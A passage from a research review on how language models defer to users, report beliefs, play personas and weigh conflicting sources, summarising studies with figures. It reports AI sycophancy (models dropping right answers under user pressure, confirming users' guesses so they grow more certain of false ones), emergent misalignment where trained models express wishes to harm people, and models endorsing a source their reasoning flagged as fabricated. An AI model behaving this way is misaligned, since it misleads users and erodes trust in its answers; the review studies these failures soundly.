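Seo and colleagues also separated two kinds of change that a single flip rate combines. Averaged over nine topics, the models abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 19.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion, and corrected a wrong answer 52.8% of the time after a right suggestion. They were also easier to mislead on hard questions. In geography, they abandoned 43% of their right answers on the hardest questions after wrong suggestions, and 11% on the easiest. Both patterns are roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since a model should update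 more when it is less sure.

Larger models were better at keeping right answers, but no better at correcting their own errors when the user suggested a wrong answer. To do that, they had to reject both the suggestion and their own first answer.

Some of the apparent mistakes in this study may not be mistakes. One of the questions on which models gave way most often asks what kind of animal a water moccasin is. The expected answer and the "wrong" suggestion may just differ in how specific they are, such as "snake" and "viper", and a water moccasin is both.

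### Measuring deference without an answer key

Many questions that people bring to a chatbot have no agreed answer, so nobody can count the errors. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid the problem by comparing a model with itself. They ask the same question twice, once with a nudge toward an answer ("It is certainly the case") and once with a nudge away from it ("It is certainly not the case"). The score is

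S = log₁₀ [ (P(yes | nudge toward yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudge toward no) + τ) ],

where each probability is the share of prompts that get a "yes", and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 80% of questions after the first nudge and 40% after the second, S is about 0.3. A model that ignores the nudges scores 0.

They tested six models on moral disputes from Reddit, comparisons between two written answers, and debate questions. Nearly all the scores were positive, and they generally rose as the user sounded more certain. On the moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which means it was about 3.3 times as likely to condemn the person who posted when the user did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.35 times as likely.

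Very high scores need careful interpretation because they depend on τ. With τ at 0.000001, Mistral scored 5.97 in one condition because it chose the favoured answer about 93% of the time after one nudge and never after the other. That score seems to indicate a nearly millionfold difference, but the same behaviour would score about 2 if τ were 0.01.

The user who is right 60% of the time offers no facts or arguments, but her opinion still justifies a small shift, and it should decide the answer to an evenly balanced question. Bhalla and Gligorić therefore go slightly too far when they argue that, because the nudges contain no new facts, any shift is a response to social pressure. S measures how much a user's stance affects a model, but not how much it should.

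### How agreement affects what users believe

An agreeable model can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths imagine a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis. The chatbot responds with examples that fit the hypothesis, and the user treats them as a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that such users grow more certain of their first guesses but, on average, get no closer to the truth. The users' mistaken assumption about where the examples come from is enough to cause this, even without wishful thinking.

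The researchers tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw 2-4-6 and had to work out the underlying rule, that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both rules but seems to favour the narrow one. Among even numbers up to 100, the narrow rule allows 48 sequences and the true rule 125,000, so a random draw is about 2,600 times as likely to produce 8-10-12 under the narrow rule.

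In each of three rounds, participants made a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received new sequences from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The chatbot behaved differently in each of five groups.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples against the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% | not listed here |
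| Examples that fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the default chatbot, which had no instruction about which examples to choose, found the rule about as rarely as people using one told to confirm every guess. People who saw random sequences found it five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they learned that their first guess was wrong, so their confidence fell sharply.

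Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contrary examples was not statistically significant. People in the random group were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating, and results from a number puzzle may not apply to politics or medicine. Still, the experiment shows a harm that fact-checking would miss, because every sequence could obey the true rule and still leave the user more confident in a false one.

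According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people rated its answers as higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that such chatbots made people less willing to repair a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right. If users prefer answers that mislead them, developers who train models on users' ratings will find it hard to remove sycophancy.

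### What a less agreeable model loses

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic, but Bhalla and Gligorić found this unreliable. On debate questions, the instruction made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to disagree with the user. A longer prompt worked better. It included ten worked examples in which the model, before answering, considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, then what it would say if the user had suggested nothing. At the highest level of user certainty, Opus's sycophancy score fell from 1.40 to 0.02, but Haiku, which already tended to disagree with the user, did so even more.

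They also checked whether this prompt makes a model ignore evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when the prompt contained explicit evidence for or against a claim. This is encouraging, but they ran the check on only one model.

Shapira and colleagues found a clearer drawback. Their anti-sycophancy prompts mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less willing to follow experts, textbooks and tools. Across prompts and other simple remedies, the reduction in giving in to users and the reduction in following these other sources had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the small open ones. Such remedies can also harm other abilities. One prompt cut Llama's rate of giving in from 57.4% to 21.8%, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.4% to 37.2%.

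Pruning the weights behind factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on how warmly the models praised users' work or validated their choices. Shapira and colleagues infer that "sycophancy" may cover several problems with different causes. If so, fixing one may not improve the others.

Further training is more expensive but can have large effects. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapted a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which needs no answer key. A model answers the same true-or-false question many times, and each time also predicts what share of the answers will be "true". An answer scores higher if it is more common than predicted. For example, if 70% of the answers are "true" and the typical prediction was 60%, each "true" scores log(0.7/0.6), about 0.15, plus a reward for an accurate prediction. They prove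 that in a large group of answers, under their assumptions about how models answer, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one.

After this training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time instead of 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The gain in accuracy shows that the model wasn't merely stubborn on this test. But a 4% rate is good only when users give no good reason to change the answer. It would be a serious fault if the users had noticed real mistakes, so a fair test needs both users who are right and users who are wrong.

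People can also reduce sycophancy by changing how they ask. Dubois and colleagues (2026), whose results Mytsyk and colleagues summarise, found that turning a user's assertion into a neutral question works better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Someone who suspects that the Sun orbits the Earth would do better to ask which one orbits the other. A user with only a hunch loses nothing by asking neutrally, but the man outside the closed shop would be leaving out the best evidence available.

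## Speaking for a viewpoint without holding it

An assistant that tells a user the Sun orbits the Earth may be deferring to the user's opinion, or it may be following a request to answer as Aristotle. A model can do at least four things with Aristotle's view, and each has its own standard of success.

| What the model does | Example | What makes it right |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the view | "Aristotle believed that the Earth does not orbit the Sun." | He believed it |
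| Predicts what he would say | "Aristotle would have told Copernicus that the Earth stands still." | He would have said it |
| Speaks as him | "The Earth stands still, as anyone can see." | The words are faithful to him |
| Adopts the view | The model itself treats "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" as true | The Earth does not orbit the Sun |

A report of what someone believes can differ from a prediction of what they would say, because people don't always say what they think and some questions never came up for them. Aristotle had no beliefs about Jupiter's moons, but a model could still predict what he would say on seeing them through a telescope. To speak as him, the model gives such a prediction in the first person. Researchers call the ability to do this faithfully on request "steerable pluralism". A model can report Aristotle's views, predict them or speak as him without treating his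 claim that the Earth is motionless as true. If it had adopted that claim, it would also assume a motionless Earth when asked to plan a flight to Mars, even if nobody mentioned Aristotle.

### Telling a belief from a fact

Reporting a belief seems the easiest of the four, since "Aristotle believed that the Earth stands still" is true whether or not the Earth moves. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. A larger version of the study, covering 24 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Dolan (2025) reports its main figures in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*.

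The benchmark, KaBLE, starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects. Half are facts from sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half are versions with a key detail changed to make them false. KaBLE uses each sentence in 13 kinds of question. Some are about whether the sentence is true, some about what a speaker or a third person believes, and some about nested knowledge, such as "James knows that Mary knows X".

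The models had the most trouble with false beliefs stated in the first person. Given "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", the right answer is always yes. GPT-4o gave that answer 98.2% of the time when X was true and 64.4% when X was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. When the question became "Do I *really* believe", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%, though "really" invites doubt in ordinary English.

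The newer models recognised false beliefs 95% of the time when the believer was someone like James or Mary, but only 62.6% of the time when it was "I". They can evidently distinguish a belief from a fact, so something about the user's own beliefs interferes with this. A likely explanation is that developers train assistants to correct mistakes made by the user, who is in the conversation, unlike James or Mary.

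This suggests an objection to the study, that correcting a user may be helpful rather than confused, since someone who believes that people use only 10% of their brains would probably like to know that it is false. But "No, you don't believe that" is a false statement about the user, and it doesn't correct the belief. James Zou, the study's senior author, told Dolan that an AI tutor has to acknowledge what a student is confused about in order to help. A good tutor would say "Yes, you do, and here is the mistake." The benchmark allows only "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable", so a model inclined to correct the user may pick "No" as the closest option. People also confuse correcting a belief with acknowledging it. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* says the models failed to *correct* false beliefs, which is nearly the reverse of the finding.

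Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% mainly checked whether X was true. If X was false, the models recognised the user's belief 25% of the time when their reasoning mainly checked X and 76% of the time when it didn't. Across four phrasings, such as "I think" and "I am certain", accuracy on false beliefs was 48.3% with no added instruction, 37.2% when the models were told to check the facts and 80.7% when they were told not to.

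Other phrasings fit the same explanation. In the five largest models, accuracy on false beliefs held up until the user claimed to be 100% confident, then dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points. With "I seriously doubt that X", the models did *better* when X was false, as if they had been asked whether the doubt was justified. The largest accuracy gap between true and false claims, 50 points, came from "I vaguely remember that X". Some of that gap may reflect correct English usage, because "remember", like "know", normally implies that X is true.

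So the objection seems largely right that the models fail because they answer a different question, not because they lack the ability. This is still a fault in an assistant that takes notes for a doctor or summarises a witness's testimony, where the record should show what the person believes. About a fifth of the answers were also still wrong with the best instruction, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models.

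Results are mixed for more complicated reports of belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which one character has a false belief about a colour, another knows the truth, and the model must say what the second thinks the first believes. Frontier models made no errors, but base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, usually by giving the true colour. The study notes that the base models may contain the necessary computation without displaying it. *OmniToM* (2026) asked models to list and label the beliefs of characters in stories as well as answer questions about them. Some models answered every question correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while he was away.

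### Why predicting text calls for a model of the author

Predicting what a particular person would say is close to what pretraining teaches. Suppose a passage about the heavens has reached the words "The Earth". A follower of Aristotle would probably go on with "rests" and a modern astronomer with "orbits", so a predictor does better if it can work out who is writing. An ideal predictor would weigh the possible authors *a*:

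P(next token | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) · P(next token | text, a).

If the text so far makes an Aristotelian author 90% likely, and such an author would write "rests" half the time, then "rests" has a probability of at least 0.45, regardless of what information the predictor has about the Earth. If the next paragraph mentioned a space telescope, probability would shift to the astronomer. A real network doesn't have to do this calculation, but the closer it gets to the result, the better it will predict.

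*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. The model continued the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To write this, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

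The idea is older than their paper. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever produced a text. In the same year, a writer known as Janus published the essay "Simulators", which distinguishes the network from the characters it simulates. In a passage quoted in *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, Janus wrote that GPT role-plays but is not a role-player, because "role-player" implies that there is someone behind the mask. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recommends describing chatbots in terms of role-play, so that people can use everyday words for things like apparent deception without attributing human characteristics to the network.

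Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend the idea to post-trained assistants. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this model, a user who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story the network generates.

### Whether the default assistant is one more character

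Post-training seems to reuse characters that the network already represents. Some of the best evidence for this comes from activations. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction that tracks how much a model is behaving like an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training.

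The theory also explains some odd effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked can go on to express a wish to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. This mostly doesn't happen when users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that training strengthens whatever kind of character would have given the response. Putting flaws in someone's code suggests malice, unless the person asked for them, in which case it suggests obedience. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants also absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. Assistants sometimes even talk as though they were human, as when Claude referred to "our ancestors" while explaining why people crave sugar.

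But the Assistant may have a special position that no other character has. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically made heads and tails about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect the user's coin toss, so post-training seems to have changed more than the Assistant's own lines.

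Post-training might also create goals that belong to no character. Networks have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning with no human players to imitate, and developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they used to. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is, and they describe possibilities ranging from a network with no goals of its own, like an operating system that runs the Assistant, to an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask.

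The theory is also hard to refute. When Claude Haiku 4.5 said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct, Marks and colleagues suggested that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failing. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is explained as a failed portrayal, behaviour alone can't do much to test it.

The meaning of the question "What does the model believe?" depends on which side is right. If the Assistant is just one character, its default answers show what that character believes, much as a novel shows what its hero believes. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the network. If the Assistant has a special position, there is more reason to treat its default answers as the model's own, and Aristotle is a role the Assistant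 plays.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the network or the hardware running it. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, a term that leaves open whether it has a genuine mind. On this view, quasi-beliefs in two conversations can conflict without contradiction, since they belong to different entities. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term is too permissive, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has real beliefs. Either way, an entity playing Aristotle might quasi-believe that the Earth stands still or that it is playing a part, and its lines could be the same in both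 cases.

### Truth probes on a model that plays Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to look for the difference between speaking for a viewpoint and holding it. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from a period. For each persona, they had Claude write 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the persona would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. Another 120 "era-false" statements covered the same topics but were false in ways the persona would also have rejected. All 240 statements are false, so if only the era-believed ones score as truer when the model plays Darwin, the change must have something to do with Darwin's views.

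They brought out the personas in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways:

- a prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers placed before the conversation
- fine-tuning, or further training, on 300 answers in character
- a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which trains the model toward the character's voice and worldview and then on self-descriptions written as the character

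For comparison, they also made an emergently misaligned model by training it on bad medical advice.

The personas worked on the surface, since the prompted model answered questions about its name and birthplace in character every time. The researchers then scaled the probe's output so that 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also tested the model's commitment to a claim, using tests that other researchers had developed for facts implanted by training. They presented the claim as something the model had said, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often it maintained the claim. They used a separate question to check whether it would reason from the claim.

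| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 34% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on a persona changed what the model said but hardly changed the probe's scores. The model backed down from most era-believed claims, often while still speaking as the character. It defended claims that were true both then and now 65% of the time, so it had no general tendency to back down. It defended era-false claims only 0.5% of the time, so the character's views still affected its answers. The most likely explanation is that the model was role-playing.

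The other two rows are harder to compare. The misaligned model's defence rate comes from 390 statements in 13 categories, while its probe figure covers only two of those categories, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Neither set was designed to overlap with the personas' statements, so the difference between 62% and 56% doesn't show that character training produces more commitment than misalignment.

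The 0.124 is also uncertain. Sturgeon and colleagues first describe it as the rise for era-believed statements, but later as how much more those statements rose than era-false ones at layer 30. They also report that a probe trained on plain text does no better than chance on chat-formatted text between layers 24 and 30 of this model. At layer 56, where the probe does work, the same difference is 0.201, and the corresponding figure for persona fine-tuning is −0.029. Character training therefore probably did affect the internal reading, but the size of the effect isn't well established. The evidence for such a shift was weaker in Qwen 3 8B, the smaller model they tested.

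Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may measure plausibility or coherence instead of belief, and their figures give some reason to worry. Era-believed statements averaged 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model adopted a persona. Claims about the aether sound more scientific than ordinary falsehoods, and the probe may respond to that. The comparison with era-false statements reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if some personas make old-fashioned science sound more natural. However, the direction separating era-believed from era-false statements was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, which is some evidence that the probe wasn't simply detecting what the character would say.

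Another difficulty is that the results depend on which probe is used. Fine-tuning can change the truth direction, so the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. After character training, the new direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the old one. The new probes indicated that the model also represented modern truths as less true when the character's era rejected them, but the original probe didn't show this. In a behavioural test, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. This supports the new probes, but a model playing a Victorian ought to deny modern truths whatever it represents as true.

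A model's behaviour can differ from an internal reading because what it says depends on the part it is playing as well as on what it represents as true. Training can change the part without changing what the model represents as true. A good enough actor would also defend Darwin's aether against a sceptic, so a high defence rate alone could reflect either better acting or a changed view. In the fine-tuned persona models, probe scores and defence rates agreed slightly. The models defended statements with a probe score one standard deviation above the average about 27% of the time, and those one standard deviation below it about 7% of the time.

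Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a character the network already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the network's worldview. This conflicts somewhat with Marks and colleagues' account, in which emergent misalignment also selects a character. Both could be right if what the network represents as true depends partly on its *default* character. A prompt to play Darwin gives the Assistant a role without changing the Assistant itself, as training on bad medical advice does. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because misalignment still had the larger effect when the researchers trained character models on the same number of examples. The subject matter might explain it, since claims about aether are very different from claims about atrocities. A fairer comparison would ask an ordinary model to play a villain who denies the same atrocities,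 and check whether the probe still classifies his claims as false.

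## How conflicting sources are combined into one answer

Most questions, unlike a request to answer as Aristotle, don't specify whose view to give. An assistant therefore has to produce one answer from training texts that disagree, and sometimes from conflicting documents in the prompt. Pretraining, post-training, how the model uses those documents and how its output words are chosen all affect which view the answer gives.

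### Contradictory training texts

A model can learn a falsehood simply because people often write it, which researchers call an imitative falsehood. In these cases the training text has plenty of information, but some of it is wrong, so a model that predicts the text better may repeat the error more reliably. The invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied come instead from a lack of information in the training text.

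Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the TruthfulQA test in 2021 to measure whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people get wrong because of them. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models came out before ChatGPT, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. A high score today would be hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public for years.

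The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models' factual knowledge depends heavily on how often each fact appears in the training text. But frequency isn't the only influence. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gave to all the solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

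A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability when the errors were random, but 49% when they followed a consistent false rule. The second figure is about what the model would produce by copying the proportions in the texts. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar difference. When the errors were consistent, the outcome depended on frequency. The model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the texts used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors did less damage, since the correct solution still got 36% of the probability when they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, compared with 20% from copying.

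Scattered errors also help a model that has no preference for truth. Suppose half the texts about a problem give the right answer and the other half divide equally among ten wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer 50% of the time and each wrong answer 5%, so always picking its most likely answer gives the right one. If all the wrong texts give the same answer, the two answers tie. This probably partly explains why models learn so much from text full of errors, and why popular misconceptions are an exception. Krestnikov points out that this splitting looks like a preference for truth on the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. On that test, the same 86-million-parameter model appeared to prefer the correct solution 87% of the time.

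Ptolemy's astronomy is a consistent false system that has the Sun orbiting the Earth but still predicts where the planets will appear. Krestnikov's results suggest that training on equal numbers of Ptolemaic and Copernican textbooks wouldn't by itself make a model favour Copernicus. However, this is only one preprint about small models. One consistent false rule of a different design also lost ground to the correct solutions, for reasons Krestnikov can't explain.

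Texts contain clues about how reliable their authors are. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi et al., 2023) proposes that models group authors with similar features into personas, some more truthful than others. A model that has learned how careful reference works are written could give true answers in that style, even on subjects where it has seen few reference works.

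*Taken out of context* (2023) shows that models can learn which source to follow. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about every chatbot. Other descriptions named no outlet but matched one of the two. When 75%, 90% or 100% of these matched TechNews, the models learned to give TechNews's answers. *Formality is Favored* (2024) similarly explains that models trained on conflicting texts favour newspapers and scientific reports because these tend to agree with the rest of the data.

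In these accounts, a source counts as reliable when it agrees with other texts. This works well if the other texts are mostly right or make unrelated mistakes. But a large group of websites that repeat one another's errors would also count as reliable.

### From several answers to one

Even after post-training has made one voice the default, a model may still give some probability to competing answers. The method used to choose its output can hide this. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, a program that always picks the more likely one will return the same answer every time, and the user won't learn about the other.

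An assistant could instead say that its sources conflict, but many models rarely do so when they have to choose an answer from a list. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open post-trained models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation, such as a person's nationality. Nothing showed which table was right, and one option was "Can't be answered". Eight models gave that option a probability below 10%, and only one gave it a probability above 50%. Naming a source for each table made little difference for most models.

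### Which source a model follows

Schuster and colleagues also measured how much naming a source for each table changed the probability of an answer. They invented the sources too, so the models couldn't rely on the reputations of real ones. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers.

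This is a reasonable starting point when a reader knows nothing else, but some newspapers are much more reliable than others. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models account for this. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a real news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in a reliability score that combines several existing ratings.

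Over nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model changed its answer correlated only weakly with the site's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Larger and newer models were better at judging the claims, unlike in the original TruthfulQA study. GPT-5 kept its answer in 92% of cases where it was right and the site was wrong. But larger and newer models were no better at judging the sites.

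Part of the problem is that the models have too little information about the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before updating, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reliability score. The models also made only partial use of their ratings, which correlated at 0.46 with how far they then updated.

The models moved away from the truth in 22.1% of trials and towards it in 21.3%, but about four in five of the claims were false by design. A search engine would presumably return a smaller share of false claims, so the 22.1% figure may overstate how often models would be misled in ordinary use.

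Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, put each source's track record in the prompt, so the models didn't need to know it already. In invented scenarios, two sources disagreed about which of two states was correct. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the records and checked whether the model's choice changed. If the records are a fair guide and nothing else favours either side, the source with the better record has a 7/8 probability of being right, so the model should side with it every time.

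| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choice after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

All four models could identify the source with the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol consistently used that information in its answers. This weakness doesn't seem permanent. In two other 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, adding a rule for weighing the evidence made the effect of the swap 39 and 47 points larger than listing the evidence alone.

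The order of the sources can also affect the answer, though it usually has no bearing on which source is right. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), Llama models gave more weight to the first source, while GPT-4o often gave more weight to the last. Order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### Ten copies of one report

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can outweigh language models' preference for institutional sources. They paired a government agency's table with a conflicting social media claim and supported the claim in three ways.

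| Support for the social media claim | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |

Both kinds of repeated table made every model favour the social media claim. Another user might be another witness, but a second copy of one user's table adds no evidence, so this is nearly the reverse of good practice. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training a 4-billion-parameter model and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%. These models had to answer immediately, and a model that reasons first might detect the duplicate.

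A small calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose a festival is equally likely to open on Friday or Saturday, and a reporter who gets such details right 80% of the time writes "Friday". The odds are now 4 to 1 for Friday, a probability of 0.80. Nine websites then write "Friday" too.

If all nine have equally good reporters who checked independently, each report multiplies the odds by 4. The odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If all nine copied the first report, they would have written "Friday" whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Bayes' rule covers both cases:

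odds(H | r₁, …, rₙ) = odds(H) × Πᵢ [P(rᵢ | H, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁) / P(rᵢ | not H, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)].

H is the hypothesis that the festival opens on Friday, and r₁ to rₙ are the reports. The weight of each report depends only on how much more likely the report is if H is true than if H is false, *given the reports already counted*. A pure copy of an earlier report has probability 1 in both cases, so it adds no evidence.

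Usually a reader doesn't know who copied. Suppose each of the nine websites has a 90% chance of having copied the first report, and otherwise checked with its own reporter. The chance that a website writes "Friday" is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if Friday is right, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if Friday is wrong. Each agreeing website multiplies the odds that Friday is right by only about 1.07. All ten reports give a probability of 0.88, which is less than the 0.94 from two independent reporters.

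If one of the nine gives "Saturday" instead, it can't have copied, so it counts as a full independent report and cancels the first one. Nine reports now give Friday and one gives Saturday, but the probability of Friday is only 0.62, much lower than a vote count would suggest.

To combine reports correctly, a model needs at least an estimate of where each one came from, how likely its author was to copy, and how accurate the original observers were. Web pages often omit this information, as does training text, where a widely copied story can look like broad agreement. Observers who don't copy each other can still share a mistake, for example if they all read the same misprinted poster.

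Models can distinguish independent evidence from repeated evidence fairly well when the prompt states where each report came from. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and adding a second speaker who relayed the same evidence changed them by 5.7. Giving that speaker separate evidence changed them by 58.7. The same switch from shared to separate evidence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But in another arrangement of the evidence, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, so the model doesn't seem to give independent evidence more weight in every case.

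### Differing voices in a model's reasoning

A reasoning model can also disagree with itself before it answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary post-trained models from the same families on 8,262 problems. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the models' written reasoning. On a chemistry problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own earlier working: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene."

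After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions followed by answers, 21 points more likely to shift perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. The differences were larger for QwQ-32B, whose reasoning was also 29 points more likely to sharply contrast conflicting views.

These comparisons can't show that the exchanges cause better answers, since reinforcement learning may also have changed many other things. Two further experiments are more informative. Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and the model's accuracy improved. They also trained 3-billion-parameter models with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. A base model began to produce self-questioning text without any reward for doing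 so, and models first trained on dialogue-like reasoning improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early on.

There is fairly good evidence that this style of reasoning helps on problems with checkable answers. It is less clear that differing perspectives are responsible, because a model that writes something like "Wait, that's wrong" may benefit just from checking its work. A head start in training also doesn't guarantee a better final result.

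The voices all come from one network reading one prompt, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent witnesses. One voice can correct another's arithmetic error, but if the model has learned a popular misconception, all of them may repeat it. None of them can provide the festival's opening time unless that information is in the model or the prompt.

An objection can also appear in the reasoning without affecting the answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on group discussions in which four sources disagreed and one supported its claim with an impossibly precise statistic. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the statistic looked fabricated, but still endorsed the source in their answers.

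## What it takes to present a disagreement fairly

An assistant whose sources disagree also has to decide how much of the disagreement to show the user. If the user asks whether the Earth orbits the Sun, the answer is yes, and a paragraph on each side would mislead them. If the user asks whether the city should close more streets to cars, an answer that gives only one side leaves out something the user needs.

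### Settled facts, open questions and values

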